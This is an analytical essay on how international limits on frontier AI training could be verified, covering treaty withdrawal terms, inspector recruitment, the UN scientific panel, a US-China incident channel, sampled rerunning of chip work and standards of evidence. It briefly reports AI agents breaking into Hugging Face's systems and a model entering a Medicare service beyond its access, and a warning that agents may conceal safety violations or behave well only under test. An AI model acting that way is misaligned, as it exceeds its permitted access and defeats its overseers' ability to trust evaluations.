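Both MIRI drafts have unlimited duration, but a party may withdraw on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. During that year, the withdrawing party must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After it leaves, other parties may still attack a forbidden project on its territory.

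A government that wanted to leave in order to build more powerful AI would have strong reason to refuse these terms. The United States or China would hardly give up its AI industry to leave a treaty. Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to withdrawal are difficult to put into practice, and point to North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They mention stronger options that their draft leaves out, such as placing important data centres in third countries that could seize them.

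Older treaties vary in how much notice a country must give before withdrawing. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days, the first START treaty on nuclear arms required six months, and the Outer Space Treaty requires a year. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends four months for an AI agreement among NATO countries and China.

Finke imagines that a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. Members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead of that country. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre is twelve months, but developers have completed one large facility in about four. Finke uses the four-month figure, which is shorter than most notice periods and falls at the 28th percentile of those in 86 agreements from an earlier study.

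This reasoning works less well when the danger comes from the departing member rather than an outsider. The United States and China already have large data centres, and on the figures in the invented case, either could complete a forbidden run within two weeks of its obligations ending. A twelve-month notice period would give the other members longer to negotiate or prepare. But a government that feared falling behind might cheat rather than wait a year, and Finke warns that violations become more likely when an agreement leaves states too little freedom.

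Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, members of a treaty without such a clause normally have no legal right to leave. Finke relies partly on the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships. That is weak support, because the naval treaty had an exit clause and Japan used it. Finke also concedes that, without a technical means of halting one another's AI development, great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

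### Fixed terms and open-ended ones

Finke proposes that the agreement last five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions under which members could safely relax the limit. If members had not agreed on those conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

A fixed term makes joining easier, as the expiry date in the Iran resolution probably did for Russia and China. But if everyone must agree to an extension, one member can end the agreement by refusing. Finke suggests members could name a smaller group whose consent would be enough to move to the next phase. The United States and China would surely both insist on being in that group.

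Finke notes that developers who expected the limit to expire could also spend its final years preparing to expand. An open-ended limit avoids that problem but could outlast the danger it was meant to address. A country that was behind in AI might block any relaxation simply to hold back the leader.

The parties could let the limit expire after five years unless they renewed it, but keep the inspectorate counting chips indefinitely. If the limit lapsed in a quarrel, each side would still know roughly how many chips the other had, and they could restore the limit later without finding every data centre again. A government that withdrew from the whole treaty could still expel the inspectors from its territory.

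### Inspectors and their next employers

An AI inspectorate would have to recruit from the industry it inspects. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at \$80,000 to \$130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn \$500,000 to \$3 million. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have fewer well-paid alternatives than AI engineers do. The pool of candidates is also small. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, only hundreds of whom are critical to the most advanced work.

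Low pay would leave the inspectorate short of people who could recognise a disguised training run. It could also let AI companies capture the inspectorate without bribes, because inspectors who expect to work for a company in a few years have a reason not to antagonise it. The OPCW limits its staff to seven years, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues say already causes it to lose expertise. The same limit in an AI body would make inspectors look for new jobs just as they had become most useful.

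Both MIRI drafts put further pressure on inspectors by letting the inspected state approve the inspection team. An inspector rejected by the United States or China could never work on the most important cases, so ambitious staff would learn to be acceptable to both. The treaty could limit each government to a few objections a year. It could also pay inspectors closer to industry salaries, give them long contracts, and temporarily bar them from joining companies they had inspected.

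The paper proposes using American and Chinese government inspectors, which would reduce one of these risks, because a Chinese official is unlikely to go easy on an American company in the hope of a job there. But the inspectors would answer to their own governments, as some experts on the North Korea panel did, and the company would reasonably suspect them of spying.

Higher salaries would need a larger budget, and AI companies are an obvious source. cknoll proposes that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, give about \$1 billion to found an agency. The money would stay in escrow until enough other contributors joined. Every company that wanted to be recognized as a legitimate frontier developer would also have to pay, so that no single donor could dominate.

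That would protect the agency better against one company than against the whole industry. The few American companies that hold most of the world's AI computing power could jointly threaten to stop paying. If governments collected a compulsory fee on large chip purchases and passed it to the agency under a fixed formula, the companies would still bear the cost, but they could not withhold the money whenever they disliked an inspector's report.

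## Monitoring AI without a treaty body

Governments can monitor one another's AI development without a treaty. The UN already has a scientific panel on AI, several governments run institutes that test models together, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to warn each other about serious incidents. None of these arrangements gives anyone the right to inspect a data centre. Spying on a rival's data centres and refusing to sell it chips do not require the rival's consent, but few governments can do much of either.

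### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. In February 2026 it approved the panel's forty members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States opposed. An American vote against the appointments would have blocked them in the Security Council, but no state has a veto in the General Assembly. The absence of a veto had already allowed the Assembly to set up its archive of evidence on Syria.

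Like the Syria archive, the panel cannot order a government or a company to open its records. The founding resolution asks the experts to assess existing research and report once a year, without prescribing policy. It also excludes military AI, which an inspectorate would particularly want to see.

The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than four months after it first met on 3 March and days before governments gathered in Geneva for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to its effects on jobs, security and children. The panel warns that by the time the evidence about a risk is clear, it may be too late to act.

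A second publication, in September, came closer to an investigation. During the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the panel's brief on the breach. The panel found that the agents had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it, a combination researchers had long warned about. It concluded that stopping this breach did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents, and suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

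Within months of the breach, a UN panel named a leading American company and criticised how developers train their agents, and no government vetoed it. The UN's experts on North Korea could seldom do the same to a Chinese or Russian company. But the AI panel had no right to see OpenAI's records and had to rely on what others disclosed. If both companies had kept the breach quiet, the panel would probably never have heard of it.

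The United States cannot close the panel on its own. It could tell American companies and agencies not to help, or lobby against the next set of members when the current three-year terms end in 2029, though it would need many more allies than it found in February. It would be easier to ignore the panel. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by a former negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues that such panels need both scientific independence and political legitimacy, and decline without the right balance. Some of the panel's statements may make that balance harder to keep. When the preliminary report came out, co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist, said that the forces driving AI "are not the forces that will deliver its benefits". She may be right, but a hostile government could quote this as evidence that the panel is political.

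### The testing institutes

A handful of governments have specialists who test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. In November 2024 Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to link these teams. China was not a founding member. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

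The network's main practical work has been joint testing. In the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same tests on one of Meta's openly released models and found that small differences in method could change the scores. Later exercises covered more languages and included agents that carry out tasks by themselves. The exercises were meant to make tests comparable across countries, not to catch governments or companies breaking rules.

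The network dropped "safety" from its name after American policy changed. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to guard against what the department considered burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The centre kept testing models, and that September it published an unfavourable evaluation of several from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The United States therefore still has testers that a monitoring coalition could use, but their instructions include resisting the kind of foreign oversight such a coalition might want.

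The network could still become something like the eleven-state team that monitors the North Korea sanctions, because it has trained staff and some experience of working together, and it needs no UN vote. DeepSeek releases its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so the American centre did not need China's permission to test them. The most capable American models are closed, and outsiders can test them before release only if the developer agrees. A coalition that tested whatever models it could get would therefore learn much more about Chinese models than American ones, and China could fairly complain of bias.

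Testing a finished model also reveals little about how much compute went into it, or whether the developer has a stronger, unreleased one. The institutes would need access to data centres and company records to find out. Members could each require this access by law and share the results. But the United States could refuse to pass such a law, or order its institute to stop sharing, and the other members would be unable to monitor American data centres.

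### The US-China channel

The United States and China, the two countries with the most AI development to inspect, have begun to talk directly about AI. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Beijing announced an AI dialogue as a formal result of the leaders' May 2026 summit, while Washington at first issued no matching statement. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, quotes him as calling for a move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers.

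Presidents Trump and Xi approved the idea in Washington later that week. Their governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), commit them to a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The wording is almost identical, except that the White House uses "super intelligence", its preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text has "AI". *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

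The US and China promised another exchange by the end of November, but it is unclear whether they held a separate meeting for it. On 10 November, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there had been technical-level conversations but there was nothing to announce (IANS, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, 2026). A week later, neither government had announced a date, who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after a warning (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

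Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish basic safety limits. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but it doesn't mention agreed limits or a round of the dialogue. Even if the leaders did agree on limits, nobody can monitor compliance until the governments say what the limits are.

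### Why a warning proves little

If a Chinese company lost control of an AI agent and it entered an American electricity company's network, Beijing could use the channel to tell Washington that the intrusion was an accident. Washington would learn about the intrusion sooner and might be less likely to treat it as an attack. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche compares the channel to Cold War crisis contacts, according to EconoTimes. He argues that the two countries still lack a shared understanding of when to send a warning or how to respond to one, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

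The United States would still have to rely on China's account of what happened. It could not examine the agent or the company's records, or tell whether China had left anything out. A lack of reports would be even harder to interpret, because it could mean that nothing had happened, that Chinese officials did not know about an incident, or that they had chosen not to report it. A government can only pass on what its companies tell it. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service, and Australia's government did not hear about it until September.

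A warning could still help verifiers, because it would commit a government to an account of events that its rival could check against its own intelligence. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes adding consultation and a review after each incident, with technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists taking part. If the reviewers could question each other and ask for records, the channel would begin to provide some verification.

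IAPS, a Washington think tank, would model its dialogue on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, a US-China forum about military safety at sea. The forum is a sensible starting point, but China cancelled its meetings in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Either government could stop taking part in the AI dialogue just as easily, and might well do so in the kind of crisis the dialogue is meant for.

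The dialogue could also stop if the two countries' trade consultations broke down over tariffs. China's commerce ministry said the first session, in September, took place within those consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

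### Three approaches to checking

Better technical tools could reduce how much each side has to take on trust. In their paper on US-China verification, Shih and colleagues first turn broad goals into claims that somebody can check. "We develop AI responsibly" is too vague, but "this data centre ran no training job above 10²⁴ FLOP in October" is either true or false. They then discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification.

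Oversight relies on auditors who read company records, inspectors who visit sites, and employees who answer questions or report wrongdoing. These methods need little new technology, but a government can turn inspectors away and a company can prepare its staff for interviews.

With proof-based methods, a developer supplies evidence that another party can test for itself, ideally without seeing the model or the data behind it. Infrastructure-based methods put monitoring equipment into the chips, the network cables or the building's power supply to record activity as it happens. A government would find it harder to falsify these records afterwards, but someone has to install the equipment first.

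In practice, the approaches depend on one another. An inspector may have to confirm that a sensor is in the right place, and a proof is only as reliable as the records it is based on.

### Rerunning a sample of the work

One promising method combines all three. Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed an early version in 2023. Suppose the United States and China agree on the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and an American company declares a data centre with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Inspectors want to check whether the company's log of what those chips did last month is accurate.

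1. Inspectors count the chips. In thirty days, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours, and the company must account for all of them.
2. While the chips work, the company saves regular snapshots of each job. It gives the inspectors a hash of each snapshot, a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. The hash does not reveal the contents, but if the company later changes the snapshot, the hash will no longer match.
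3. At the end of the month, the company hands over a log that states what each chip was doing in each hour.
4. The inspectors pick some chip-hours at random, so the company cannot know in advance which ones to prepare.
5. For each one, the company loads the starting snapshot, the program and the data into a sealed computer that both governments have examined. The computer confirms that they match the hashes, repeats the work and compares its result with the next snapshot.
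6. The computer reports only whether the results agree, and then erases everything else.

A small random sample of the log is enough to detect a hidden training run. At half their rated speed, the 10,000 chips would need about 2.3 days for a 10²⁴ FLOP training run, or 7.7% of the month. If the company disguised those hours as ordinary work, the chance that *k* random checks would find at least one false entry is 1 − (1 − 0.077)ᵏ. Thirty checks give a 91% chance of catching the company, and sixty give 99%. Sixty checks would take one chip about sixty hours, less than a hundred-thousandth of the work in the log.

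This calculation assumes that every false entry fails its check, but a cheating company would try to make false entries pass. It could record busy chips as idle, so inspectors would also need to read the electricity meter. It could claim that a half-hour job took an hour, so inspectors would have to time the rerun on the same type of chip. It could also do the declared work on secret chips elsewhere and copy in the results, but a company with that many secret chips could use them for the forbidden run instead.

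Splitting the run into several small jobs would be a better way to deceive inspectors, because every log entry would be accurate and every rerun would succeed. The hashes would help somewhat, since inspectors can use them to see when one job starts from a snapshot that another produced. Inspectors would still have to judge whether the two jobs belonged to one training run, because the sealed computer can confirm the arithmetic but not its purpose.

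There are also engineering problems. Two chips that do the same calculation in a different order can round numbers slightly differently, so the computer comparing the results has to accept small mismatches without leaving much room to cheat. Chips in a large training run also exchange data constantly, so to repeat an hour of one chip's work, the company needs a record of what that chip received from the others.

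Developers already save snapshots, and the mathematics of sampling is old. The difficult part is building a complete system that two hostile governments would trust, and no international agreement uses one. Harack and colleagues made their five-year estimate only in 2025. In July 2026, according to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, leading figures at the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Their request suggests that the tools were not ready.

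Several parties would have to agree before anyone could install this system. The data centre's owner and the developer using it would have to cooperate, and cloud customers might object because their private data could turn up in the sampled hours. The American government could forbid it on security grounds. China would need to be sure that the sealed computer was not rigged, and the United States that it was not leaking secrets. The two governments might have to choose the computer's parts at random from ordinary stock and let each side take some of them apart.

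Once running, the system would prevent some familiar forms of obstruction. No committee would have to approve a result, and no diplomat could edit a report that consisted only of "match" or "no match". But the United States could still have the equipment unplugged, and China would then know little more than that the checks had stopped.

### Checking a safety test

Similar tools could confirm that a model achieved the score its developer reported, and that the public is using the same model. The developer would give the other government a hash of the model, then run the test in a protected part of a chip that outsiders cannot alter. The chip would sign the result together with the hash. Later, inspectors could send questions to the public service and rerun a few of them on the tested model to check that the answers are consistent.

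Nvidia's H100 already has a protected mode that can produce such signatures. But China would have to trust an American company not to help the US government forge one, and the United States would have the same worry about a Chinese chip. Each side might insist on a second check using equipment it understood.

A genuine score can also be misleading. The UN panel warned in its September brief that current training methods can lead agents to knowingly break safety instructions and conceal it. If a model behaves well only during testing, a valid signature would prove that the test took place but not how the model behaves afterwards.

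### What chip suppliers can demand

A government that controls the supply of chips could require buyers to admit auditors as a condition of sale, or sell only chips that report their location. To check a location, a trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and measures how long the signed reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A slower reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, since the connection may be poor.

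The United States is in the best position to monitor AI without a treaty body because American companies design most of the leading AI chips. It doesn't need a UN vote, and the buyer's government cannot veto a refusal to sell. The buyer can still disconnect a chip that reports its location, but the seller would notice and could refuse the next order.

However, the United States has mainly used this leverage to keep China from getting the best chips, rather than to monitor what China does with them. It tightened its restrictions again just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new limits among the threats to the two countries' détente. Denying chips partly conflicts with monitoring their use, because Washington can't attach conditions to a sale it refuses, and the refusal gives Chinese developers more reason to use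 domestic chips that don't report to American servers.

China has some leverage of its own. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many electronics manufacturers need, and reduced supplies to the United States (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Taiwan, the main chip producer, and the Netherlands, whose company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, could in theory also demand inspections of American data centres. They are unlikely to try because both rely on the United States for their defence.

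Supplier leverage therefore lets the United States and its partners monitor their customers, but it gives nobody comparable access to the United States. Other countries would also find it hard to tell a real safety demand from a commercial one, particularly while Washington is negotiating over chips and tariffs.

### Satellites and spies

National technical means work without the target's consent and do not depend on selling it anything. Satellites can photograph a data centre under construction, its cooling equipment and its power lines, and heat sensors can help show when it is running. Spies and intercepted messages may reveal who ordered the chips and what they are for.

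These methods work best on very large projects. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. A gigawatt site could therefore power around 700,000 of them, and it would be nearly impossible to hide. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example would use only about 14 megawatts, which an ordinary factory can use. Yet they could exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in less than three days. Outside observers could probably enforce a limit on giant data centres much sooner than a limit on training runs of that size.

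A state that expects surveillance can also adapt by building underground, spreading chips across several ordinary buildings or buying them through front companies. Hiding is still difficult, because each of these methods adds cost and delay, and a large operation has many employees who might talk. But the watching government would often have suspicions it could not confirm without entering the site.

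Commercial satellites let people outside intelligence agencies do some of this work. Epoch AI, for example, uses satellite images and building permits to track the largest data centres. Commercial images help countries without their own satellites, although much of the supply still depends on American companies. In March 2025 the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images provided through an American government programme. It could do the same to a coalition using such images to examine American data centres.

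The United States and China can each learn a lot about the other in this way, and each decides what to publish. Most other governments have no independent way to find a hidden data centre. If both powers broke an agreed limit, or chose to ignore each other's breaches, a country such as Kenya or Brazil might learn of it only from a leak.

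## How much weight the findings carry

If a leak suggested that an American company had broken an AI agreement, the government of Kenya or Brazil would have to decide how far to trust it. It could question Washington on thin evidence, but it would want much more before joining sanctions. Companies often need less than that. A bank can drop a customer named in a report without having to prove anything. Courts need the most evidence, because the accused can respond and the judges have to give reasons.

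Without the Security Council behind it, an AI body would have to persuade governments, companies and judges one at a time.

### Standards of proof

In 2006 a working group of the Security Council set out how panels of experts should handle evidence. Experts should rely on genuine documents and their own observations where they can, corroborate other claims through independent sources, and let the people they accuse respond. *Resolution 1732 (2006)*, which the Council adopted unanimously, only "takes note with interest" of these methods, so each panel had some freedom in how strictly to follow them. Panel members later told a review of UN sanctions, summarised in its *Compendium*, that clear public rules on evidence would make governments more willing to share information.

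The right of reply is fair to the accused, and it also improves the evidence. An accused company may produce a contract that disproves the claim, or confirm part of it while denying the rest. In October 2002 a UN panel on the Congo's natural resources named a businessman close to Zimbabwe's president, Robert Mugabe, and he sent the panel his objections the following January. He later sought compensation from the European Union for its sanctions on him. The judgment, reprinted in The Insider's *Mugabe ally loses EU sanctions compensation case*, sets out the panel's accusation and his answer.

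The investigators who blamed Syria's air force for chemical attacks needed "reasonable grounds to believe" that it was responsible. The International Criminal Court requires the same for an arrest warrant, "substantial grounds" to send a suspect to trial, and proof "beyond reasonable doubt" to convict. If the investigators and the court mean roughly the same thing by "reasonable grounds", the findings on Syria could justify arresting a commander but not convicting him.

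Governments can also use the standard of proof to block a finding. In 2019 the United States estimated that North Korea had imported many times its annual limit of 500,000 barrels of refined petroleum in the first ten months of the year. It sent its images, data and calculations to the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea, which recorded that Russia and China "requested more conclusive evidence". They may have had honest doubts about an American estimate, but a government that never says how much evidence would be enough can keep asking for more. An AI verification body could make this harder by putting its standard of proof in writing before it investigates anyone.

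The eleven-state team, MSMT, describes its certainty more loosely. In its report on North Korean workers abroad, it concedes that it cannot independently verify everything in the media reports it cites, but expresses "high confidence" in its assertions as a whole. A single confidence level is too coarse, since the team may have much better evidence for a particular visa scheme than for the number of workers in China. Giving a confidence level for each finding would be more informative.

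### How judges sorted the evidence against Uganda

The Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Uganda at the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, over an invasion that began in August 1998. The two governments gave the judges evidence that included UN panel reports, press articles and witness statements.

The International Court of Justice (2005) said it would be cautious with material prepared specially for the case or from a single source. It preferred accounts given at the time by people with direct knowledge, and it paid particular attention to admissions that hurt the side making them. It also gave weight to evidence that impartial people had never challenged and to testimony that experienced judges had tested by cross-examination.

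The Congo alleged that Ugandan troops took part in an airborne attack on Kitona, some 1,800 kilometres from Uganda's border, on 4 August 1998. The judges found this unproven. The Congo said captured soldiers had testified to it, but never produced their testimony. One of its witnesses, an airline pilot, was interviewed by a Congolese security official more than three years after the attack. Some press reports relied on a single news agency story, and others gave no source. In a letter to the Security Council at the time, the Congo itself had blamed Rwanda. The judges did accept the evidence for the capture of the town of Beni on 7 August, because the Ugandan commander had described it himself.

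The judges did not automatically accept evidence from the UN. When they considered whether Uganda controlled a Congolese rebel movement, they set aside passages of a report by the UN Secretary-General that acknowledged relying on second-hand accounts. They accepted the UN panel's reports on the looting of gold and diamonds only "to the extent that they have later proved to be probative".

Much of the proof came from an inquiry that Uganda had set up under Judge David Porter after the UN panel published its allegations. Porter's commission questioned officers under oath, and both countries accepted its report. The judges concluded that Ugandan soldiers, including some of the most senior officers, had looted the Congo and that Uganda was responsible for their conduct. They found no credible evidence that looting was government policy.

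The UN panel may therefore have contributed most by prompting an inquiry that had powers the panel lacked. An AI body could have a similar effect if its finding led a parliament or a national court to question a company's engineers under oath.

Judges can still disagree about how to apply such rules. Kateka, whom Uganda had appointed as a judge for this case, complained in *Dissenting opinion of Judge ad hoc Kateka* that his colleagues had given little weight to more than 140 documents that Uganda used to show Sudanese support for its enemies. The Congo had filed those documents itself, so he thought they should count as an admission.

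In its ruling on compensation in the same dispute, the International Court of Justice (2022) held that the standard of proof may depend on how serious the alleged acts are. It also said that judges must take investigative reports into account, particularly those from UN organs.

Judges would not have that reason to pay attention to a body without a UN mandate. It is unclear whether any court has weighed a report by the eleven-state team, but the 2005 judgment suggests how one might do so. Judges would probably be wary of figures from one unnamed government with an interest in the result. They might give more weight to Laos's partial confirmation of the team's findings, because Laos had little reason to invent an awkward fact about itself.

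### Evidence the accused cannot see

Even a Security Council decision may count for little in court if nobody produces the evidence behind it. In October 2001, at the request of the United States, a Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people linked to al-Qaeda, and the European Union froze his assets. In 2008 the European Commission decided to keep him on the EU's own list, although it had only the UN committee's short summary of reasons.

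In 2013 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that such a listing needs a "sufficiently solid factual basis". The authority has to substantiate at least one adequate reason, and the accused does not have to prove his innocence. The summary contained five allegations against Kadi. One, about unnamed firms in Albania, was too vague. The other four were specific enough, but Kadi had answered them in detail and the Commission could not back them up. The judges thought his hiring of a suspected associate of Osama bin Laden in 1992 might have justified listing him in 2002, but was too old to be enough by 2008. They upheld the annulment of his listing.

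EU judges uphold some listings. In *Judgment in Case T-619/15* (2017), the General Court of the European Union upheld a freeze on the funds of two companies that traded in Central African diamonds.

The case against Kadi would have failed even if the evidence had been secret. EU judges can examine confidential evidence themselves and may give the accused a summary of it. If he still cannot answer it properly, they must consider whether to give the evidence less weight. The same rules would apply to sanctions over AI. If the European Union sanctioned a Chinese developer because of American intelligence, and the United States refused to show the judges any of it, the developer could probably get the sanctions annulled.

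The judges also recognised that a listing exposes a person to public suspicion. An expert report can do the same without a listing, and a bank may close the person's account as soon as it reads the accusation. The accused may then have no decision to challenge in court, so a fair chance to reply before publication matters more.

Governments can also use secret evidence to defend themselves against a public UN report. Campaigners asked the High Court in London to stop British arms sales to Saudi Arabia, which was leading a bombing campaign in Yemen. The UN's panel on Yemen had reported "widespread and systematic" targeting of civilians, according to Rights and Security International's *Court ruling dismisses the challenge to halt UK arms sales*. When the case went to appeal, the Campaign Against Arms Trade (2017) listed the panel's reports as essential reading for the judges.

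The British government replied that it had information the campaigners' sources lacked. The judges examined top secret material, including high-resolution images, according to New Law Journal's *High Court arms sale challenge fails*. The campaigners could not see this material, so they could not challenge it. The High Court dismissed the claim in *Campaign Against Arms Trade v Secretary of State for International Trade* (2017). According to the Law Gazette, the judges wrote that the secret material gave "valuable additional support" to the government's position.

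In 2019 the Court of Appeal overturned that ruling because ministers had not tried to find out whether earlier strikes had broken the law. Neither court had to decide whether the UN panel was right. If an AI body accused an American company, the US government could likewise defend the company with classified records. Those records might show that the company was innocent, but foreign experts could not check.

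### Five kinds of evidence about AI

Much of the evidence about a forbidden training run would come from someone with a reason to mislead.

| Evidence | Who could forge it | Who could check it | Could the body publish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed chip logs | The operator, by mislabelling jobs; the chip maker, by misusing its signing keys | Inspectors who rerun samples | The result of the check, but not the logs |
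| Power data | The operator or its electricity supplier | Inspectors with their own meter | Probably, as monthly totals |
| Satellite images | Whoever supplies the image | Anyone with an image from another supplier | Commercial images, yes; spy satellite images, rarely |
| Whistleblowers | The witness, or a government behind the witness | Investigators with access to records and other staff | The allegation, without identifying details |
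| Secret intelligence | The government that supplies it | Allies with their own sources, or a panel with security clearance | Usually only a conclusion |

A chip's digital signature can show that the chip produced a record and that nobody has changed the record since, but it cannot show that the operator declared every chip or labelled every job honestly.

An electricity meter can reveal that chips the operator recorded as idle were running, but it cannot distinguish a forbidden job from a permitted one, because answering customers' questions at full load uses about as much power as training a model.

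Satellite images are easier for outsiders to check. Software can now generate a convincing picture of a building, so investigators should get the original file directly from the supplier, and preferably a second company's image from the same week.

A whistleblower may be the only available source who knows what a job was for. The judges in the Uganda case valued direct knowledge, but they disregarded a deserter who was working with a Congolese military commission on his statement. An engineer who had moved to a rival country and was cooperating with its government would raise the same suspicion. Investigators could ask the engineer when the job started and which machines it used, then compare the answers with the logs. They might have to keep those details out of the published report to protect the engineer.

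Secret intelligence is the hardest evidence to assess, because a government could invent it, exaggerate it or misread it. Inspectors may also count one source as three if three allies pass on reports that all come from the same intercepted call. They could ask each government whether it shares a source with another member, though some would refuse to answer. It would be safer to use intelligence as a tip about where to look, as the UN's North Korea experts did, and to base the finding on other evidence.

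The IAEA compares three streams of information: what a state reports, what inspectors collect, and everything else, including news reports and tips from other states. Krawec recommends that an AI verification body use overlapping sources in the same way. She also suggests that developers would be more willing to hand over hardware lists if the body kept those lists confidential, as the IAEA does with states' declarations. Comparing sources helps much less if the same mistake or lie has reached all of them.

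### An invented example: 1,000 data centres

Suppose an AI body screens 1,000 data centres once a month, and two of them are breaking the rules. Its test catches a violator 90% of the time and wrongly flags an innocent site 1% of the time. On average, each round flags 1.8 violators and about 10 of the 998 innocent sites. The share of alarms that are right is:

1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 9.98) ≈ 15%

The test is fairly accurate, but most of its alarms are false because far more sites comply than violate. A 15% chance of a violation is a good reason to ask the operator for an explanation, but not to accuse a government publicly.

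Now suppose the body also runs a second, independent test with the same error rates, and acts only when both raise an alarm. It catches 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.62 violators per round and wrongly flags 998 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.1 innocent sites:

1.62 ÷ (1.62 + 0.1) ≈ 94%

In exchange, the body misses 19% of violators in each round, compared with 10% before.

The 94% figure assumes that the two tests are independent, meaning that an innocent site that sets off one is no more likely than other innocent sites to set off the other. Real tests often fail together. For example, an unusually large but legal job could set off both a company's electricity meter and a heat sensor overhead, because both respond to power use. If a tenth of the innocent sites that set off one test also set off the other, double alarms would be right only 62% of the time. If half of them did, double alarms would be right about 25%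 of the time.

If both tests cover only declared chips, a company can evade them by keeping chips in an undeclared building, so the true detection rate could be far below 81%.

The body could check its assumption that the tests are independent by spending a year visiting every site with a double alarm. It would expect about one false double alarm if the tests were independent, and about twelve if a tenth of the false alarms overlapped. This would work only if governments let inspectors in, and the state with the most to hide would be the most likely to refuse.

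Other evidence also affects how likely an alarm is to be right. If a whistleblower's report had already led inspectors to see a one-in-ten chance of cheating at a particular site, a single alarm there would be right about 91% of the time. This assumes the report and the alarm are independent. If the whistleblower had merely noticed the same surge in power use that set off the alarm, the alarm would add very little.

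### How much doubt is tolerable

Governments cannot calculate whether 94% is good enough, or whether missing a violator is worse than accusing ten innocent companies. Daley (2026) illustrates this in *Proving the Negative* with the early 1963 negotiations over a complete nuclear test ban. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides argued about inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, and the United States asked for seven.

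Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government would accept, and neither came from a seismologist. Inspections also gave the other side a chance to spy. The negotiators never agreed on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

Technical evidence still limited what anyone could reasonably claim. A country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but estimates of how well this would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. According to Daley, opponents of a ban could choose the assumptions that made cheating look easiest, while supporters could stress how hard it would be and the consequences of getting caught.

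Daley expects a similar fight over how large a hidden training run inspectors must be able to detect, how reliably, and how soon. He also worries about a vicious circle. A government that fears spying shares less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand more access, which makes the government fear spying even more.

Governments would find it easier to agree on the standard of evidence before they knew whom it would hurt. A treaty could require an operator to explain a single alarm and allow an inspection after two independent alarms. The body could then name a violator only if it had reasonable grounds, had considered the accused government's reply and had more than one kind of evidence. A government could still reject a finding, but it would find it harder to invent a new standard afterwards.

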